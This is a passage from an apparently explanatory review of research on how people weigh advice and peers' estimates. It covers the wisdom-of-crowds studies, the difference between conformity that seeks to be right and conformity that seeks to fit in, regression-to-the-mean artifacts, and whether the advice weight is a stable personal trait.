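Yaniv attributes egocentric discounting to people knowing the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the advisor's. If so, people who know more about a question would discount advice more, because they can think of more reasons for their answer. The better-informed students did give advice less weight (0.20) than the less-informed students (0.33).

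But they had good reason to, since their own estimates were better. Given the two groups' average errors, the formula puts the best weight on peers at about 0.47 for them and 0.64 for the other group. Both groups gave their peers roughly 0.3 less than that, so the difference between the groups could be sensible use of what they knew. The main thing to explain is why both gave too little.

The rainfall task tests that more directly, because students and advisors had the same kind of information and students knew how much each side had. When both had the same number of measurements, the average weight was 0.44 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.44 among Chinese students and 0.38 among German students. Unequal information therefore can't easily explain all of the discounting, though it may explain some, since students could see their own measurements but not the advisor's.

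People may also discount advice because they think they are better judges than others. Yaniv argues that such a bias would not explain why people give more weight to good advice, or to any advice when they know little. The bias could still play a part, because someone can overrate their judgment in general and still recognise a hard question. It could also explain the remaining discount in the rainfall task. The students knew that the simulated advisor used its measurements as the average participant would, and many may have thought they could do better than average.

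People may also feel committed to an answer once they have given it. Yaniv doubts this, because the experiment put little pressure on students to stick to their answers. But there is evidence from Himmelstein and Budescu, and from Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, that people make more or better use of advice when they have not given their own estimate first. These results fit both explanations, though, because forming an estimate gives people reasons for it as well as a commitment to it.

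A lack of statistical knowledge seems to matter less. Fernandez Duque found that many people did not understand why averaging helps, but those who understood it better were no more sensitive to the number of advisors. Mannes's participants knew that larger groups were more accurate but still gave them too little weight. Soll and Mannes found that people average more readily when their own estimate is not involved, which also suggests that knowledge is not the main obstacle. Teaching people the value of averaging may therefore do little unless they also apply it to their own opinions.

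People also seem reluctant to disregard either their own estimate or the advice completely, even when they should, and no form of self-favouring explains this. In the first rainfall experiment, students who had measurements should have ignored an advisor who was only guessing, but they gave the advice an average weight of 0.08. When only the advisor had measurements, they gave the advice an average weight of 0.89 instead of 1, though clipping at 1 could account for part of that shortfall.

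### What happens to the group

If everyone in a group revises their estimate, the effect on the group's average depends on whether they all give their peers the same weight.

Suppose every member sees the group's mean, m, and moves a share w of the way towards it:

x2 = m + (1 − w)·(x1 − m)

The differences from the mean add up to zero before and after each round of revision, so the mean stays the same. Each round multiplies every difference, and therefore the spread, by 1 − w. At a weight of 0.39, one round leaves 61% of the original spread and four rounds leave 14%.

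Suppose three people estimate 100, 120 and 200 when the true answer is 110. Their mean is 140. If each moves halfway to it, they end up at 120, 130 and 170, and the mean is still 140. But the average squared error falls from 2,767 to 1,367, because the person who was furthest off gets much closer to the true answer.

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found something close to this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. Their five-round experiment with 144 students in Zurich is the one Mavrodiev and colleagues later reanalysed. Between rounds, students saw their group's mean estimate, every member's estimate, or neither. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with each other.

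When students saw each other's estimates, the spread of those estimates fell sharply, but the error of the group's geometric mean did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, or outside it. Yet these students became more confident than those who saw no one else's estimates.

Anyone who judges a panel by how closely it agrees can be misled when its members have revised towards each other. Suppose twelve forecasters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error of their mean is about 2.9. If they each revise four times, giving the group's mean a weight of 0.39, the standard deviation of their forecasts falls to 1.4. An outsider who treats the revised forecasts as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.4, although it is still about 2.9.

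Whether this "undermines" the wisdom of crowds depends on whose accuracy matters. Lorenz and colleagues use the identity

average individual error = collective error + diversity

where individual error is the squared distance of an estimate from the truth, collective error is the squared distance of the mean from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. In the three-person example, 2,767 = 900 + 1,867 before the revision and 1,367 = 900 + 467 after it. If diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, the average member must have become more accurate.

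Farrell (2011) made this objection in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, after analysing the same data. Rauhut (2011) replied in *Reply to Farrell* that individual improvement can go together with "collective tunnel vision". Both are right. A student who wants a better answer should look at the others' estimates, while an observer who wants to know how uncertain the group is should collect the estimates before the members see one another's.

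The mean can move if people give different weights. Its change equals minus the covariance between members' weights and their first estimates, so it shifts towards the estimates of those who move least. If the person at 100 stays put and the other two move halfway to the mean, the mean falls from 140 to 133, closer to the true answer of 110. If only the person at 200 stays put, it rises to 150.

A group therefore benefits when its more accurate members move less, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Crowd control*, the answers that students changed least had been more accurate to begin with. Almaatouq and colleagues found the same tendency in their scatter-plot game, where connected groups also made smaller errors than groups of people who worked alone. But the absolute weights in that study may exaggerate the tendency, because players who found the plots hard to read may also have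 changed their answers more erratically. In some conditions players could also see how well others had done and choose whom to follow, so resistance to influence was not the only reason for the groups' success.

The experimenter can also move the mean by choosing which estimates to show. In *Crowd control*, showing students estimates somewhat above the median improved the group's accuracy more than showing random ones, because it counteracted their tendency to guess too low. This requires knowing the direction of the bias in advance, since a wrong guess would move the group further from the truth.

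Larger experiments don't show that influence is reliably good or bad for a group's average. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which collected more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people, reports that influence led to herding and made the crowd less accurate in some cases. The safest approach for a forecasting team is to record everyone's first estimate before members see each other's. Once the outcome is known, the team can compare the average of the first estimates with the average of the revised ones, and check whether the members who revised least were more accurate.

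## Does the weight measure conformity?

A forecaster who moves 40% of the way towards a panel's average has a weight of 0.4, whether they think the panel knows something or just don't want to be the odd one out. Whether the weight measures conformity depends on how conformity is defined and which motives the experiment rules out.

### Following others to be right, or to fit in

Deutsch and Gerard (1955) gave psychologists the standard terms for these motives. Under informational influence, people move towards others because the others may be right. Under normative influence, they move to be accepted or to meet an expectation, whatever they think the answer is. Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, call both kinds of movement conformity, but in everyday use the word usually means the normative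 kind.

Two older experiments illustrate the difference. In the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room with a point of light and asked how far it moved. The light was still, but a still light seems to drift in complete darkness, so nobody had a good basis for an answer. People who gave their estimates together converged on a common range, and they kept to it when they later judged alone.

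In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got this wrong. When several actors first gave the same wrong answer aloud, the real participant agreed with them about 37% of the time.

Sherif's participants seem to have believed the group's range, while most of Asch's could see the right answer and sometimes gave the wrong one anyway. Some of Asch's participants, however, said they had begun to doubt their own eyes. When Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's task with people answering anonymously from separate booths, agreement with the wrong majority fell but did not disappear.

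### What private answers and pay for accuracy remove

Judge–advisor experiments resemble Sherif's task more than Asch's, because people don't know the answer and usually reply in private. In the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students sat in isolated cubicles and were paid only for accuracy, so anyone who moved towards the group without believing it could expect to earn less. Most of the research is similarly impersonal. In 111 of the 129 samples that Bailey and colleagues pooled, participants dealt with the advisor through a computer, and in only two did they meet the advisor face to face.

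Another way to check is to replace the peer with an algorithm. In one experiment in *Dynamic modulation of social influence by indirect reciprocity* (2021), 36 people who knew that their partner was an algorithm still gave its answers an average weight of 0.28. Nobody needs an algorithm's approval, so a wish to fit in with peers is probably not the main reason for weights of the usual size. But people may also feel that the experimenter expects them to use the number on the screen. That would be a normative motive too, and replacing the peer doesn't remove it.

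Social motives do appear in experiments that allow for them. Mahmoodi and colleagues asked 60 people to remember where a dot had appeared on a screen, rate their confidence and look at a partner's answer. The participant then revised their own answer on half the trials and watched the partner revise on the other half. Each participant had four partners in turn, two presented as humans and two as computers. All four were simulated, and in each pair one moved a lot towards the participant's answers while the other hardly moved.

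People moved further when they were less confident, whether their partner was a human or a computer. They also moved further towards a human partner who had just moved towards them, but not towards a computer that had done the same. *Reciprocity of social influence* (2018) had already found this difference.

Beliefs about accuracy don't explain this. Participants rated the two human partners about equally good at the task, and they rated themselves as worse than the partner who ignored them. If accuracy were all that mattered, they should have listened to that partner at least as much as to the other, yet they listened less. This is good evidence of normative influence in a private, numerical task, although the estimated effect of confidence (0.30) was nearly twice that of reciprocity (0.17). The usual procedure also gives participants little chance to reciprocate, because the peer's number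 is fixed and they never see the peer respond.

Using one advisor instead of a group reduces the pressure further. But as *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* (2024) points out, people may still compare themselves with a single partner.

Pressure to fit in could also affect the first estimate. In Zurich, students' first estimates varied less when they knew that the others would receive information about those estimates. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have felt uneasy about giving answers far from everyone else's. The difference came mostly from the questions about crime, so it may not hold for other topics. If the effect is real, the weight doesn't capture any of it, because the weight only measures how far people move from their first estimate.

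### Questions of fact and matters of opinion

If a question has no right answer, people can't become more accurate by following others, so any movement might seem to show a wish to fit in. Bailey and colleagues found that when the advisor was described neutrally, people moved 55% of the way towards the advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 35% on objective ones. They see the difference as a sign that normative motives contribute.

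They also give a rival explanation, that people feel less sure of themselves on such questions and suspect the advisor knows more. Following others can be informational even on matters of taste because, as Mahmoodi and colleagues point out, people who are unsure what they like may use other people's preferences as a clue to their own.

The category of subjective or uncertain questions is also very mixed, ranging from ratings of doctors to forecasts of stock prices and coffee sales, which have right answers that nobody knows yet. Across all kinds of advisor, the average weights were 0.27 to 0.42 in five samples that forecast stock prices and 0.51 to 0.68 in three that forecast coffee sales. Two groups of young children deciding how much to feed some animals gave advice weights of 0.69 and 0.75. A wish to fit in doesn't obviously explain that pattern, and the studies differed in many other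 ways.

A hard question is hard for the peers too, so difficulty is a reason to follow them only if they seem to know more. Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour*, had groups of six people judge either the percentage of a colour in a picture or the number of objects in it. On a common scale of 0 to 100, the median error was about 12 for colours and 23 for objects, but the median weight on the group's mean was almost the same, at 0.32 and 0.34. If uncertainty explains the gap in the meta-analysis, it is probably because people thought the advisor knew more than they did.

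In a 2025 study, *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, 177 Australian residents judged the ages of 24 faces and how trustworthy the same faces looked. The advice was the average answer of an earlier group, but the screen did not show its source. People gave the advice more weight for age (0.54) than for trustworthiness (0.39), the opposite of what the meta-analysis would predict.

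Difficulty can't easily explain the reversal, because participants rated trustworthiness as harder to judge. They were also more confident about it. Many may have seen no reason to correct an opinion, since other people's guesses can help you estimate a stranger's age but can't settle whether the stranger looks trustworthy to you.

The effect of distance fits this explanation. People whose age estimates were further from the advice tended to give it more weight (a correlation of 0.37), while people whose trustworthiness ratings were further from the advice tended to give it slightly less (−0.16). The paper suggests that a wish to align with the group may explain the trustworthiness results. That seems doubtful, because people followed the advice less on that task and did not know that it came from a group.

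This comparison is better evidence than the gap between studies in the meta-analysis, although it covers only one question of each kind. An earlier experiment by Van Swol, which the paper cites, supports the same conclusion, because people took more advice on maths problems than on film ratings. The higher weight on subjective questions is therefore weak evidence of normative influence. A more direct test would vary whether the peers see the revised answer, since a wish to fit in should matter more when they do.

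### Movement without influence

People can also appear to move towards a group that has not influenced them at all. Suppose someone has a steady belief, b, but makes a random error each time they state it. Their two estimates are

x1 = b + e1

x2 = b + e2

where the errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. The group figure lies a distance D from the belief, so g = b + D, and the person ignores it. The movement and the measured distance are then

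x2 − x1 = e2 − e1

g − x1 = D − e1

The first error, e1, appears in both. If the group figure is above the belief, a first estimate that happens to be too low makes the distance longer, and it also makes the second estimate likely to be higher. A regression through the origin therefore gives a positive slope:

slope = E[(e2 − e1)·(D − e1)] / E[(D − e1)²] = σ² / (D² + σ²)

If σ is 10 and D is 30, the slope is 100/1,000, or 0.1.

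For example, suppose a person believes the answer is 100 and the group figure is 130. On one trial they say 90 and then 100, moving 10 of the 40 units towards the group, which gives a weight of 0.25. On another they say 110 and then 100, moving 10 units away from a group figure that was 20 units off, which gives a weight of −0.5. The first trial counts four times as much in the regression because its starting distance is twice as large, so the estimated weight is 0.1.

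The plain average of the two weights is −0.125, which makes the same person look slightly contrary. Clipping each weight to 0–1 before averaging gives 0.125 instead. So somebody who ignored the group can appear to have followed it or resisted it, depending on the method of analysis.

The false slope grows as the group figure gets closer to the belief. With σ at 10, it is 0.2 when D is 20 and 0.5 when D is 10. Fitting an intercept doesn't help if the group figure is above and below the belief equally often. If the group figure is always 30 units above, fitting an intercept raises the false slope to 1, because only the first error changes the distance.

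If the person really does move a share w of the way from the belief to the group figure, the slope becomes

slope = (w·D² + σ²) / (D² + σ²)

In the example, a real weight of 0.3 gives a slope of 0.37.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed that it can produce apparent conformity to group ratings that people have never seen. They asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, the students saw a black box that supposedly hid the group's rating. Half an hour later, they rated the faces again.

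Students' second ratings had shifted towards group ratings they hadn't seen, and the standard analysis found this shift highly significant. It disappeared when Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating. The problem came from the limits of the scale. A group rating can't be higher than 8 or lower than 1, so the computer mostly set the group rating below students' high ratings and above their low ones.

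Noise accounts for only part of the apparent conformity in such experiments. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, ran a similar task with 54 women and showed the group's ratings to only half of them. When women in the other half had rated a face one point above their own average, they rated it 0.37 points lower, on average, the second time. Schnuerch and colleagues used this figure to correct the results of the women who had seen the group's ratings. Those women's average conformity score, based on the correlation between the group's deviation and the change in rating, fell from 0.235 to 0.100, so more than half of the apparent conformity was noise, but the rest was still clearly above zero.

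### Why it helps to show people their first answer

Participants in those two studies had to rate every face from scratch the second time. When the screen shows people their first estimate again, as in the study of age and trustworthiness, someone who wants to ignore the group can enter the same number, including whatever error it contained.

If the second estimate keeps a share r of the first error, the false slope becomes

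slope = (1 − r)·σ² / (D² + σ²)

When r is 0.9, the slope in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The risk is greatest when people answer again from scratch after a long gap. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues cite work by Vul and Pashler in which people gave different answers when asked the same question twice with a delay in between.

Manufactured advice also avoids the problem if the computer places it at a random distance above or below the first estimate. The distance then does not depend on e1, so noise is as likely to move the person away from the advice as towards it. This works only if the scale has room in both directions, which the rating scales lacked.

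Neither method rules out the possibility that people moved closer to well-informed peers just by reconsidering the question. To measure this effect, researchers need people who answer twice without seeing anyone else's estimates.

### Control groups that see nobody's answers

Lorenz and colleagues included such a condition. For two of the six questions in each session, students gave five estimates while seeing only their own latest answer. Their estimates hardly narrowed, whereas they did narrow when students saw each other's answers. Most of that narrowing must therefore have come from seeing the other students' estimates, and very little from noise or reflection.

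*Networked collective intelligence improves dissemination of scientific information regarding smoking risks* (2020) also had a control group, which revised its estimates by reflection alone. Everyone had three rounds of 30 seconds each, so the groups differed only in the social information they received. *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits* (2019) applied the correction from Schnuerch and colleagues to ratings of trustworthiness, again using people who had rated every face twice without seeing the group's opinion. The trials without a recommendation in the experiment by Love and colleagues serve the same purpose without requiring a separate group.

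To correct a weight, the researcher can pair the control group's answers with the group figures they would have seen and run the same regression. Call the slope in the control group c, and the slope among people who saw their peers s. Under the noise model above, the real weight is

w = (s − c) / (1 − c)

With slopes of 0.37 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.27/0.9, or 0.3, the true value in the example. Subtracting one slope from the other gives 0.27, which is slightly too low. The formula assumes the errors are equally large in both groups, which could be wrong if seeing a disagreement makes people think harder.

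The control experiment by Vande Kerckhove and colleagues tested how consistently people revise their estimates, not whether the weight measures conformity. They secretly repeated 10 of the pictures and showed each participant the same peer answers again, shifted to keep the same distances from the participant's new first estimate. Any difference between the two revisions shows how erratic people are when nothing relevant has changed.

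This unpredictable part had a typical size of 5.4 points for colours and 8.2 for objects, while people's answers typically changed by about 12 points between the first and last rounds. So no model could have predicted a good deal of the movement. But repeated pictures can't separate the influence of peers from second thoughts, because someone who drifted towards the truth in the same way both times would also look consistent.

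### Influence at a weight of zero

Someone with a weight of 0 may still have been influenced by the group. Agreement from peers can raise people's confidence without changing their answer. Peers can also stop people from changing it. Suppose someone starts at 100 and would have dropped to 90 on reflection, but sees a group figure of 120 and decides to stay at 100. The weight is 0, although the final estimate is 10 units higher than it would have been without the group.

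Some people respond late to their peers' estimates. In *Individual Belief Revision Dynamics in a Group Context*, Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues (2015) asked 38 Swedish students to estimate percentages, such as the share of Swedes aged 15 to 24. The students answered each question eight times and saw the latest answers of two to five others before each revision. Most often they kept their previous answer, and a model that predicted no change did better than five models of averaging or trimming.

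In the first revision, the students moved less than the other models predicted, but in the second they moved more. Someone who scored 0 at first may have needed to see the disagreement twice before moving. By the second revision, though, some of the others had changed their answers, so part of the later movement could be a response to new information.

Most experiments stop after one revision, so they would miss any later movement towards the group. In the study by Vande Kerckhove and colleagues, the median weight for objects fell from 0.34 in the first revision to 0.18 in the second. If the group mean did not change, a person with both of those weights would cover about 46% of the distance to it, but an experiment with a single revision would measure only 34%.

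A low weight can even be a social response. In the experiment by Mahmoodi and colleagues, people moved less and less towards the human partner who ignored them, but did not do so with the computer. Their low weights were partly a reaction to being ignored by a person.

### Is the weight a stable trait?

Calling someone a conformist implies that they would also follow others on different questions and on different days. Within a single experiment, people differ consistently. Jayles and colleagues (2017) used the first 24 questions to form "confident" and "follower" groups, which still behaved differently on the last five. The test needed new questions because groups chosen for their extreme weights will always differ on the questions used to choose them, even if only by chance.

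But the differences may come from knowledge as well as personality. A person who knows a lot about geography could be classed as "confident" in that experiment and as a follower in one about the weights of animals.

Advice taking is more consistent than some similar effects. *Assimilation to External Cues*, a 2025 conference talk by Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, compared it with anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, and hindsight bias, in which people who have learned the right answer remember their earlier estimate as closer to it than it was. In data from three published experiments with 344 participants in total, the reliability of individual scores was high for advice taking, moderate for hindsight bias and absent for anchoring.

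An effect can be strong on average without some people being reliably more prone to it than others. The three experiments used different questions and scoring methods. According to the talk, these differences could not fully explain the gap in reliability, but a study with one common procedure was still only planned.

In the study of faces, some of the consistency carried over from facts to opinions. People who gave more weight to advice about age also tended to give more weight to advice about trustworthiness, with a correlation of 0.60. Knowing a lot about ages shouldn't affect how someone judges trustworthiness, so this suggests something more general than knowledge. It may be a fairly shallow habit, though. Both tasks used the same faces and display in one 15-minute session, so people who didn't bother to change their answers would have scored low on both.

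*Unleashing the BEAST* (2019) introduced a standard test of the weight, the Berlin Estimate AdjuStment Task. People see a picture of a group of animals for a few seconds, estimate how many there are, see the estimates of one or more earlier participants and answer again. The test takes about five minutes, and *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* (2020) describes it as a reliable measure of individuals. General knowledge hardly helps with counting animals, which removes one of the two explanations for the "confident" and "follower" groups.

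Stable differences between people in the weight they give advice would have practical uses. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, use each person's weight to identify people who resist influence, and rely on that subgroup to improve a crowd's estimate.

The weight can still change with age. *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword* (2022) used the animal task and found that weights fell during adolescence. Bailey and colleagues list the study's average weight as 0.47 among ten-year-olds and 0.23 among sixteen-year-olds, though each age group had fewer than 25 people. The study treats the task as a measure of how peers affect beliefs, because social values and preferences are irrelevant to the number of animals in a picture.

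If the weight measured a general tendency to conform, it should be related to other signs of that tendency. So far the evidence mostly shows no such relationship. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's weights and the "big five" personality traits, a standard set that includes agreeableness.

Lavender Forsyth, Chaudhuri and Atkinson (2023), in *Validating the dual evolutionary foundations of political values in a US sample*, gave Americans the animal task and asked them whether people should follow group rules and obey leaders. Neither these values nor a standard measure of authoritarianism predicted the weight, and an earlier finding of a link did not replicate. People who think others should conform seem no more willing than anyone else to revise their own estimate of the number of animals. If the task is as reliable as its users report, measurement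 noise is not a good explanation for this null result.
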